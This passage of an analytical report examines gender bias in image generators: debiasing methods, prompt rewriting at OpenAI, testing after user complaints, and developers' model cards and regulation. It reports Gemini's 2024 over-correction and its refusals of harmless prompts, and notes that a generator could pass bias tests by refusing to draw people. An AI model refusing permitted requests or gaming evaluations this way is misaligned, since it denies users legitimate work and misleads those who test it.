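None of these methods targets depiction bias, where, for example, a woman engineer is shown posing while a man in the same job is shown working. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the layout of a picture settles early, and they based a fix on this. For the first steps, their sampler follows the average of what the model would do for "man" and for "woman", then switches to the requested gender. On four generators, this removed 79–97% of the gender gap in features such as posture, gaze and activity, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. It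 needs about 1.2 times as much computation. When the researchers tried Fair Diffusion on the same problem, the women in their example pictures were still posing or idle.

### What better balance costs

Some methods improve balance but make the pictures worse. FID, a common measure of quality, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs, and lower is better. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no gender labels. It cut a measure of gender imbalance from 0.317 to 0.015, but FID worsened from 72.4 to 87.1. Two older methods in the same comparison reached 0.024 and 0.028 with slightly better FID than the unaltered model, so the loss of quality isn't inevitable. FairRAG also improved FID, from 85.3 to 51.8, perhaps because it copies from real photographs, but the people in its pictures could still have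 deformed hands and small faces.

Other methods make the generator worse at following instructions. Several of them edit the prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that the image model receives) to remove whatever separates "man" from "woman", so a user who asks for a woman may no longer get one. In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) report moderate losses in image quality and prompt fidelity with this approach. They also had to add back some random variation, because the edited prompts could otherwise produce men who looked feminine.

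Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, measured how often this happens. They applied four such methods to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people checked 500 pictures from the five gender-specific prompts with the poorest match between prompt and picture.

| Method | Gender skew when the prompt states none | Correct gender when the prompt states one |
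|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.9 | 75.4% |
| Orth-Proj | 39.6 | 53.4% |
| Orth-Cali | 41.5 | 56.6% |
| SFID | 41.1 | 67.2% |
| Lian and colleagues | 39.7 | 74.6% |

Orth-Proj and the new method reduced the skew by almost the same amount, but with Orth-Proj, the model drew the requested gender only slightly more often than chance. The gain in balance was also modest, from a skew of 47.9 (a split of about 84 to 16) to 39.7 (about 78 to 22). All four methods also lowered a general score for how well the pictures matched the prompts, from 32.8 to at most 24.2.

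### The prompt

A developer can also leave the image model alone and change the prompts it receives. In July 2022, OpenAI added diversity to DALL·E 2 at the product level. For DALL·E 3, it tuned ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide how ChatGPT rewrites prompts, and also tried having another language model rewrite them again. These are the relative scores for all six configurations.

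| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The second rewrite helped far more than tuning did. For speed and simplicity, OpenAI launched with the tuned system prompt alone, which scored 64.0, and so got only about a fifth of the available improvement. Developers have an incentive to choose the weaker fix because users notice a delay on every picture, but few would notice a stereotype from one picture.

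Rewriting prompts had side effects, especially in early versions. ChatGPT sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for any. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a palace of golden potatoes with tiny potato kings. An added trait could also change more than the person it described. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the background, and describing the guitarist in a concert scene as Asian affected the apparent race of the violinist.

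A general instruction to be fair can make stereotyping slightly worse. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied newer generators that use a built-in language model to interpret the prompt. On plain job prompts, a fixed fairness instruction raised the average bias score for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5. Their method, FairPro, has the language model identify which stereotypes a particular prompt might trigger and write an instruction for that prompt. This lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746, though SANA's pictures matched the prompts slightly less well.

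Removing the built-in system prompt had little effect on gender skew in tests by Park and colleagues. On a scale where 1 is the most skewed, the score fell from 0.925 to 0.917 for Qwen-Image and rose from 0.906 to 0.916 for SANA. These results only weakly support their argument that system prompts are an important source of bias. Most of the gender skew must come from somewhere else, such as the language model or the image model. FairPro lowered the scores to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and 0.771 for SANA, so the pictures were still far from balanced.

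*KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a more elaborate prompt rewriter that works with any generator, including closed commercial ones. It looks up relevant entries in a collection of about 1,200 statements about stereotypes and cultures, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. In a separate step, GPT-4o scores the rewritten prompt, and the system accepts it if the score is high enough and the meaning is close to the original. The rewriter has to keep any gender the user has stated.

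Rewriting prompts had mixed results. For GPT Image 1, the gender skew across all pictures fell from 0.05 to 0.01, but the average skew within each prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.13. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the overall skew rose from 0.04 to 0.18, while the skew within prompts fell from 0.27 to 0.21. One possible reason is that the rewriter sometimes names a gender itself. If it turns "a chef" into "a middle-aged male chef" and the system uses that prompt ten times, all ten chefs will be men, so the rewriter has to vary the gender from picture to picture.

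Some of the paper's figures also look wrong. It reports tests on eight generators, but every result for "GPT-5-image" is identical to the one for GPT Image 1. The paper has no comparison with GPT-4o rewriting prompts without the collection of statements, so it can't show how much the collection helps.

### Who receives the fix

Rewriting a prompt can change the image a user gets, but it doesn't change the image model. If ChatGPT changes "a veterinarian" to "a woman veterinarian", the model draws a woman because the prompt specifies one. The model's default for "a veterinarian" stays the same, so anyone who sends the original prompt directly to the model still gets the old result.

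| Change | Users of the developer's app | Customers using the API | People who download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer releases the new version |
| Guidance or retrieval | Yes | If the developer runs it there | If they run the extra software themselves |
| Prompt rewriting | Yes | If the developer runs it there | Only if they add their own |

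Whether a developer fixes the model itself or only an app built on it matters most for open-weight models. The four generations of Stable Diffusion in *Newer Is Not Fairer* had no chat model to rewrite their prompts, and the labelling software classed 82% to 99% of the scientists they generated as men. A company could build an app that produces balanced images on such a model while thousands of other developers built apps with the original skew.

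Developers also need to test the product, because testing only the base model would miss errors that prompt rewriting introduces, such as extra people in an image of a potato palace.

### Testing again after the change

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests whether a model, after a fix, produces a skewed mix of genders when the prompt states none, or the wrong gender when the prompt states one. It also compares the error rates for men and women, since a fix could cause errors on requests for women but not on requests for men. A developer should add prompts whose context implies a gender, because Gemini's over-correction in 2024 involved prompts whose context implied a race.

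| Prompt | Example | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| States no gender | "a doctor" | Nearly every picture shows the same gender |
| States a gender | "a female civil engineer" | The figure is a man, or a woman who isn't doing the job |
| Implies a gender | "a goalkeeper at the Women's World Cup" | The figure is a man |
| Needs no people | "tiny potato kings on thrones" | The picture contains added people |

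Prompts that state a gender can also reveal other stereotypes. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A developer who checked only gender would mark those pictures as correct.

The developer should run each set on the old and new versions of both the base model and the product, including some prompts the team didn't see while working on the fix. For prompts that state no gender, a tester needs about 200 pictures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% women for a single job. The tester should also count pictures without a usable face. In one test of *KG-FairDiff*, the software found 395 fewer faces after the rewriting, so part of any change in the gender balance could have come from which faces it missed.

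The developer also has to decide in advance how much accuracy it will give up for balance. Orth-Proj and the method from Lian and colleagues would have seemed equally good if the developer had looked only at prompts that state no gender. With a rule that the share of images showing the requested gender may fall by at most two percentage points, the developer would have rejected Orth-Proj and accepted the other method.

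## How do reports after release change the tests for the next model?

Developers can't think of every prompt in advance, so some of their best test material comes from people who have used the product. But a complaint usually concerns a few bad pictures from one version of the product. To test the next model for the same problem, someone has to turn the complaint into a set of prompts and a rule for passing.

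### From one complaint to a test

Suppose a teacher complains that four pictures of "a scientist explaining an experiment" all showed men. A developer could turn that into a test in five steps:

1. Save the exact prompt, the pictures, the date, the product version and the earlier conversation. The conversation matters because, as OpenAI noted with DALL·E 3, its context can bypass the rewriting that adds diversity.
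2. Try to reproduce the problem by sending the prompt 100 times in new conversations. A balanced generator would return four men one time in 16, so the teacher may just have been unlucky.
3. Write a family of related prompts with other sciences, settings and wordings. Add some that a fix should leave alone, such as "a female chemist explaining an experiment".
4. Choose a pass criterion before generating any more pictures, for example that at least 20 of every 100 pictures for each open prompt show women.
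5. Run the set on every later version, and keep some of the prompts from the team that trains the model.

The pass criterion has to allow for chance. A generator will fail this criterion 46% of the time if its true share of women is exactly 20%, but only about 1% of the time if the true share is 30%. When a new version fails narrowly, the developer should generate more pictures before concluding that the stereotype has come back.

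### DALL·E 2: complaints lead to a change

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique for DALL·E 2 prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". It said pictures flagged by early users had helped inform and evaluate the technique. Few companies have linked user reports to a change so directly, though OpenAI didn't explain how it used the pictures.

OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL·E 2's pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. It also didn't publish the number of users or the prompts. It gave no separate result for gender, so the figure doesn't show whether the model drew more women as firefighters.

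Users soon worked out part of the method. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The system had apparently added those words to the end of the prompt, and the image model had copied them onto the sign.

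OpenAI then told New Scientist that it added a race and gender to prompts that didn't specify them, "with weights based on the world's population". For gender, that means aiming for roughly equal numbers of men and women in every job, including nursing. OpenAI refused to give the magazine access for its own tests. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind its training data.

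### DALL·E 3: real requests become test prompts

The trial of an early version of DALL·E 3 gave OpenAI test prompts and a reason to retune how ChatGPT rewrites prompts. The trial requests reflected what people typed, and GPT-4 wrote extra prompts for problems that rarely came up naturally.

The clearest published example of a problem found in a trial, addressed and then retested concerns public figures. About 3,500 pictures from the trial contained one, sometimes when the user hadn't asked for anybody by name. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a filter for finished pictures. It then tested the launch version on 500 trial requests that were likely to produce public figures, and only 0.7% still did.

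Refusals explain much of that low rate. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the requests, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 1.9% of the remaining requests produced a public figure. It is reasonable to refuse to make a fake photograph of a politician, but not to refuse to make a picture of a doctor. A test for stereotypes therefore has to count refusals separately, or a generator could pass by drawing fewer people.

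OpenAI published no such result for gender. Its report includes sample portraits of veterinarians before and after the retuning, but it doesn't give the share of women in the images that the same trial requests produced at launch. The report therefore shows that the trial influenced the product, but not how well the change worked.

### What went wrong with Gemini in February 2024

The best-known complaints about an image generator concern over-correction, or diversity added where it doesn't fit. Soon after Google's chat app, Gemini, began generating pictures of people, users posted its images of a female pope, Black Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Gemini also often refused to draw white people, and some critics accused Google of bias against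 them.

Three weeks after the feature's launch, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan named two causes of the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts. Google paused generating pictures of people and promised "extensive testing" before bringing them back.

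Raghavan pointed out that the app was a separate product from Imagen 2, the image model it used. Albergotti (2024) also blamed the safeguards around the model in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. If the safeguards were at fault, a team that tested only Imagen 2 would probably have missed the problem.

A standard bias test might even have rewarded Google's failure. If the prompts include "a pope" and the score is the homogeneous output rate, a single female pope improves the score. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI ...*. Google needed prompts for which varied images would be wrong, and others that would expose needless refusals, since running more of the same prompts wouldn't necessarily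 have helped.

In a memo that Albergotti published in full, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming". He said Google was already seeing a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts, but he gave no figures.

Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in late August 2024, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, "improved evaluation sets" and red-teaming exercises, but not the February failure. SiliconANGLE (2024) presented these steps as a follow-up to Google's promise to improve the feature before turning it back on.

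### Did the incident lead to tests for historical accuracy?

Google's report on Imagen 3, the model that replaced Imagen 2 in Gemini, lists "real-world incidents" among the things Google considered when assessing risks. Google says the model behaved as users would expect when tested on historical and cultural prompts, but gives no score or list of prompts. The tests were run on the model, but the failure had been in the Gemini app, so the result doesn't show whether Google had fixed the app.

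In OpenAI's 2025 test of prompts with a right answer, such as "The founding fathers", GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected traits 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI didn't say how many pictures it used. With 100 from each model, a gap that size could be chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be.

A generator can score high on this test and still stereotype heavily. DALL·E 3 scored 92%, even though 86% of the people it drew for OpenAI's open prompts about individuals were men. A generator that drew only white men would get the race and gender of every Founding Father right. Developers therefore have to read the historical score alongside the results for prompts like "a doctor".

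Neither company's report says that the Gemini incident prompted these tests. In his memo, Pichai promises evaluations in response to the incident but doesn't describe any. OpenAI's use of the Founding Fathers, one of the most widely shared Gemini examples, suggests a connection. But OpenAI had already found in 2023 that rewriting could add people and traits that didn't belong in a picture, so it also had its own reason to test for this.

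Academic researchers have been more open about the connection between reports and tests. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites users' reports of wrong or offensive historical pictures as its motivation. The researchers built a test of 756 groups of people from historical events, 156 of them for gender, and used GPT-4o to label each group using Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample of 130 and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers couldn't test Gemini itself because Google had turned the feature off.

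The gender score measures whether men and women each appear in a picture if and only if they belonged to the group. DALL·E 3 scored 78.4% with a plain prompt. The score fell to 69.7% when the researchers added to the prompt that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender. It rose to 79.3% when a language model first looked up who had taken part and added those facts. The researchers also tried another diversity instruction, but its gender results for DALL·E 3 are identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

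*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also started from the Gemini incident. It proved that accuracy and variety limit each other when both are measured on the same question. With two possible answers, a model that gives the factual one 90% of the time can't have an entropy above 0.47. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which prompts call for accuracy and which for variety. However, the paper's own factual prompts don't suit image generators well. One template requests a portrait of a person representing the highest value of a statistic, such as the employment rate, which no single portrait can show.

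*Beyond Overcorrection* describes a test that separates the two kinds of prompt. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave gender and race open, 20 imply a gender and 20 imply a race. The researchers used sources such as Wikidata to check the implied traits, for example that every king of France was male. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and calculated two scores:

- **Precision** = correct traits shown ÷ all traits shown
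- **Recall** = correct traits shown ÷ all traits that should appear

If a generator draws both men and women as popes, one of the two genders it shows is wrong, so its precision for gender is 50%. If it draws only men as farmers, it misses one of the two expected genders, so its recall is 50%.

Nearly all the models, including DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3, had high precision, which fits what OpenAI and Google reported about historical accuracy. Their recall was much lower. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but was the only model that often added diversity where it didn't belong. By 2025, most generators in this test still had the older problem of showing too narrow a range of people.

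The paper wrongly says that Imagen 3 produced the Gemini pictures, so its Imagen 3 results aren't a retest of the system that failed. Some of its expected answers are also debatable. For example, it treats "maid" as female but accepts either gender for "housekeeper", so a picture of a man is marked wrong only for "maid".

### What outside investigations contribute

Press investigations often provide prompts that a developer could reuse straight away. For WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), reporters worked with researchers to write 25 prompts for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and generated ten videos from each. In the videos, all the pilots, chief executives and professors were men, while all the flight attendants, nurses and receptionists were women.

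Ten videos are too few to estimate a precise rate for any one job. If women were 9% of Sora's pilots, matching their share of US pilots, all ten videos would show men 39% of the time. The pattern across so many jobs is much stronger evidence than the result for pilots alone. A developer reusing the prompts would need more videos, and also a rule for hidden faces, since every surgeon wore a mask and the reporters couldn't always judge their gender.

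OpenAI told WIRED that it researches ways to reduce bias by changing its training data and adjusting users' prompts, but declined to give further details. Reva Schwartz, a researcher WIRED interviewed, suggested testing products with a wide range of ordinary people instead of relying mainly on AI experts, who may share similar perspectives.

Companies also responded to Bloomberg's 2023 investigation of Stable Diffusion without committing to a particular test. Stability AI told Bloomberg that it planned to train models on data from different countries and cultures but hadn't begun. It also said that opening its models would help others improve ways to measure bias. Canva, a design company whose users had generated 114 million images with Stable Diffusion, said it was working on a "de-biased" version.

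Bloomberg's list of jobs may have influenced Amazon's test of 14 occupations, though Amazon doesn't say where it got its list. Google is clearer about the influence of academic audits. In its Imagen 3 report, it cites earlier studies of professions, including those by Cho and colleagues and Luccioni and colleagues, and says its own test of generic prompts complements them.

Incident databases make such reports easier for developers to find by collecting them in one place. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, classifies the Sora findings as unintentional discrimination discovered after release. Its entry contains WIRED's investigation and a Futurism article about Sora's biases.

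An entry in the AI Incident Database is a poor substitute for the original report. The database gives the number of prompts in WIRED's test as 250, but WIRED used 25 prompts to generate 250 videos, so anyone repeating the test from that summary would get the design wrong. The number of articles in an entry also reflects press interest, not how often the failure occurs. The database lists Vox's article on DALL·E 2's stereotypes and New Scientist's article on OpenAI's attempted fix under the same incident, so counting articles would mix coverage of the problem with coverage of the response.

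### Where the path breaks

People report images that surprise them. A single picture of a female pope looks wrong, but a picture of a male engineer looks ordinary even if the generator never draws female engineers. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore hear about over-correction sooner than about a steady shortage of women. It also couldn't judge well how often ordinary users encounter problems.

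OpenAI's tests of needless refusals by GPT-4o's image generator show how much the source of the prompts matters. The refusal rates are 100% minus OpenAI's published scores.

| Source of prompts | Filters only | Filters and chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Software imitating attacks | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.4% | 0.7% |

With every safeguard on, needless refusals were about 20 times as common on red teamers' prompts as on real-world prompts. Prompts from viral complaints could distort a measured failure rate in the same way. These prompts are useful for checking that a known failure hasn't returned, but a developer needs ordinary requests to estimate how many users it affects.

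A developer can also fix the publicised example without fixing the underlying problem. During the Gemini controversy, Elon Musk shared a text answer from the chatbot that gave no verdict on whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Within days, Michigan Public found that Gemini gave a much more direct answer about Stalin's crimes. The change could have been a broad improvement or a correction to that one question. A tester would have to try similar, unpublicised questions to find out which. For an image generator, that means testing "the judges of the first US Supreme Court" as well as "the founding fathers".

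A product can also change before anyone finishes investigating it. The Milwaukee Independent made dozens of failed attempts to get DALL·E to draw a historical figure accurately. When it tested again a month later, a new image generator had solved many of the problems and introduced a few others. Because the company controls which version is available, outsiders often can't return to the old one for a fair comparison.

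Small samples make it even harder to judge whether a generator has changed. If 10% of the pilots a generator draws are women, it could easily produce no women in ten pictures one month and two the next without having changed, and a reporter might conclude that the company had fixed something.

Companies rarely say which reports led to which tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o's image generation mentions "lessons we have learned deploying DALL·E and Sora" without saying what they were. The report came out two days after the date the AI Incident Database gives for the Sora incident, so WIRED's findings probably came too late to influence the tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it later added WIRED's examples of pilots and receptionists to a test.

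## What do developers publish now, and does any rule require these tests?

Google published gender scores for Imagen 3 in 2024, and OpenAI published them for GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. Both companies and Microsoft have since released newer generators with system cards or model cards. None of the eight cards compared below gives the share of women among the people a generator draws, and none of the main EU or US rules requires it.

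### Eight recent cards

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) covers ChatGPT Images 2.0, and a later OpenAI card covers version 2.5. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) covers a standalone image model. Three Google DeepMind cards cover generators built on Google's Gemini chat models: *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). Microsoft published the other two, for MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.6.

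| Generator | Date of card | Safety results | Balance of people in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | May 2025 | "Similar to or better than" Imagen 3, no figures | Mentions a test, no result |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Kinds of testing, no content-safety results | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Kinds of testing, no content-safety results | Nothing |
| MAI-Image-2 | March 2026 | Fewer red-team findings after fixes, no figures | Nothing |
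| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Rates of forbidden pictures | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | Kinds of testing, no content-safety results | Nothing |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | September 2026 | "Broadly consistent" with the previous version, no figures | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Rates of forbidden pictures in nine policy areas | Nothing |

A company may have run a test without publishing it. For example, Google says that specialists outside the development team evaluated "representation" in Imagen 4, but doesn't say what they measured or found. The three Gemini cards don't use that word. Red teams checked the Gemini models against "policies and desiderata", but Google doesn't list the desiderata, which could include a reasonable mix of people.

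OpenAI gives the most detailed safety figures. For version 2.5, it used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and counted how many such pictures would have reached the user. The rate was 1.09% for one of the two new models and 1.41% for the other, against 1.64% for version 2.0. OpenAI found that none of these differences was statistically significant. It could report gender in the same way, by running the same job prompts on the old and new models and publishing the counts.

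Google's Gemini cards give more space to picture quality. The June 2026 card compares nine generators, including OpenAI's and xAI's, on tasks such as editing doodles, with a margin of error for each score. Google published these results even though OpenAI's model beat all of Google's at general image generation. All three Gemini cards also promote the models for "historically accurate scenes", but their factuality scores are for infographics and educational pictures. None gives a score for historical figures, which Gemini got wrong in 2024.

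Microsoft's red team tested MAI-Image-2 for eight categories of harm, which Microsoft doesn't name. After several rounds of fixes, the remaining problems generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. Users can usually get a stereotyped image without trying, so stereotyping probably wasn't one of the eight categories, unless the model was unusually balanced. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2e Model Card*, for a more efficient version, refers readers back to this evaluation. In the card for MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft promises "visually diverse outputs", meaning diverse styles and compositions, not people.

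Even newer generators are already in use. OpenAI announced Images 2.6 on 4 November and said people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the new version, covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the labelling of images as AI-made. Google began moving its Google Pics app to the Nano Banana 2.1 model on 16 November, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

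### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it cover image generators? | Does it require a count of women and men? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Yes | No, but it suggests testing for bias |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Yes, above a certain size | No |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that choose to sign it | Yes, if the Act covers the model | No |
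| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for listed sensitive uses | Only if built for such a use | No, but it requires checks for bias in data |
| US order on federal AI purchases (2025) | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | Not directly, because it is about language models | No |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. Harmful bias is one of the 12 risks it covers, and its examples include image generators that show too few women when asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. The profile suggests measuring how a system performs for different groups, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader NIST framework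 that the profile accompanies.

International standards also deal with bias. Luna and colleagues list several from ISO and IEEE, but find that regulators and standards bodies give only high-level guidance. One of the standards, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to have processes for assessing risks such as unfairness. A certificate would show that a developer has those processes, but not how often its image generator depicts surgeons as women.

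The EU AI Act is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the rules began, such as Imagen 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines count a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a level that large image generators can reach. *MAI-Image-2* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists Microsoft as a provider of general-purpose AI because of the image model of that name.

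The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The documentation must cover methods for detecting bias in the training data, where applicable, but providers give it only to regulators on request, not to the public. Luna and colleagues write that the Act also expects these providers to mitigate bias. That is a generous reading, because the specific duties for most of these models concern documents and data, and a developer could meet them without checking who appears in the images its model generates.

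The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could decide to include stereotyping among these, but the code doesn't require it to.

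The Act's most direct rules on bias apply to high-risk systems, whose providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An ordinary image generator isn't high-risk, but a product built on one could be if it served a listed purpose, such as certain uses in policing or hiring. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, so a provider needs to check which date now applies to its product.

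The US order, which President Trump signed in July 2025, instead tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers shouldn't build into a model's answers. The order also cites the 2024 Gemini image incident, but its definition covers models that respond in natural language.

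A pure image model such as MAI-Image-2 seems to fall outside that definition. Whether Gemini 3.1 Flash Image does is less clear, because it is built on a language model and produces text as well as pictures. A chat model that rewrites prompts for an image generator could also be covered if an agency buys the whole product.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the order, telling agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies, and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The order lets suppliers meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as system prompts and evaluations. A developer that instructs ChatGPT-style software to vary the gender of doctors might therefore be safer publishing that instruction than hiding it. The order does not require developers to measure the instruction's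 effect.

### THUMB cards: matching the test to the use

Luna and colleagues propose the THUMB card, short for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias". Unlike a model card, which describes a whole model, a THUMB card describes one use of the model, the harm that could result and the tests that would detect that harm.

The proposal distinguishes five harms. A generator can show too few people of one gender, tie gender to particular roles, depict people in a degrading way, work less well for one gender, or influence decisions about real people's opportunities. For each harm, the tester chooses from three kinds of measurement: labeling the gender of the figures, comparing images as embeddings, and measuring practical results, such as how often a safety filter flags pictures of women.

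This is how their card for public communication would apply to a vaccination campaign.

| Part of the card | Vaccination campaign |
|---|---|
| Context | Many people will see the pictures, which may shape their ideas about who is an expert |
| Possible failure | "A woman doctor encouraging vaccination" produces a nurse, while the same request for a man produces a doctor |
| Harms to test for | Unequal reliability, stereotyped roles, too few women, objectifying pictures |
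| Tests | Count genders against a stated target, check that the requested person appears, compare embeddings, compare safety-filter results |
| What to report | The prompts, the settings and the known weaknesses of the labelling software |

The testing gets stricter as the stakes rise. A second card covers police sketches, where a prompt about a robber might nearly always produce a man. It specifies all three kinds of measurement, repeated with different wordings and random starting points. The card for classroom and creative pictures specifies only a light check, mainly a count of genders on relevant prompts.

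Luna and colleagues based these levels on the EU's risk categories, which doesn't always work well. They treat police sketches as high-risk, but the Act lists particular police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, and drawing a suspect isn't clearly one of them. The light check for classrooms is harder to defend, since pictures seem to influence people most when they know little about a job. A developer that followed the cards closely could therefore do the least testing for uses where stereotypes are most influential.

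The cards also work better for a company with one product than for OpenAI or Google. A health agency knows what its pictures are for, but people use ChatGPT for vaccination posters, classroom displays and much else, so the developer of a general-purpose generator would need several cards, or one test strict enough for its most sensitive common use. The cards also let testers choose their own target and pass mark. Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the whole procedure in practice, and they want to study it with developers, auditors and policymakers.

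### Should publication be compulsory?

The strongest reason to require publication is that buyers could compare products. Someone choosing a generator for school materials can look up Google's own assessment of how well its generator edits doodles, but not how often that generator draws women as engineers. A rule could require every developer to use the same prompts, number of images and labelling method.

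Voluntary figures are hard to compare even when they come from one company. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that about 0.9% of its test pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 were forbidden and got past the safeguards. In September, it reported 1.64% for the same version and 1.09% for version 2.5. The prompts or the grading probably changed between the two reports, since OpenAI used version 2.0 as a baseline and didn't say it had got worse. A reader who compared the figure for version 2.5 with the April figure would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had weakened.

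Publication would also make developers more accountable for small skews that affect many pictures. If just one in a thousand images made with OpenAI's products showed a worker whose gender the user hadn't specified, that would be 4 million pictures a week. No single user can see a skew across those pictures, but the developer can easily measure it.

Outsiders can do some of this testing at low cost. Contreras tested 13 commercial models with fewer than 1,000 images. But outsiders usually have to test the product as released. Only the developer can run the base model with prompt rewriting switched off, or test a model before release, when a bad result can still delay the launch.

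A more serious objection is that developers could game the tests by balancing the jobs on a public list and neglecting the rest. An independent body could reduce this by keeping some of the prompts secret and changing them regularly. This would cost more, and the body would have to work fast, because OpenAI released versions 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 in less than seven months.

Disagreement about the right gender balance is a good argument against the government setting a compulsory pass mark, but a weak one against publishing the numbers. If a developer reported that 22% of the doctors in its images were women, readers could compare that with parity, the US workforce or any other baseline. The developer would only have to give the count for each job, the number of images and the labeller's error rates. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a public summary of training data, so AIAL could grade Microsoft's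 for clarity and completeness without anyone having to agree on the ideal training set.

Developers also have a political reason not to publish their test results. A company that reports that its generator produces mostly male doctors will face criticism for stereotyping, while one that reports an even split may be accused of social engineering, especially if it achieved this by rewriting prompts. If only one company publishes, it takes all the criticism, even if its rivals have worse results. A rule requiring every company to publish would remove that disadvantage, though it would also produce yearly rankings that politicians would argue about.

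Google left the representation results out of its Imagen 4 card in May 2025, two months before the US order, so the order doesn't fully explain the missing gender scores. It may have discouraged companies from publishing such results since then, but none of the three has given a reason for leaving them out.
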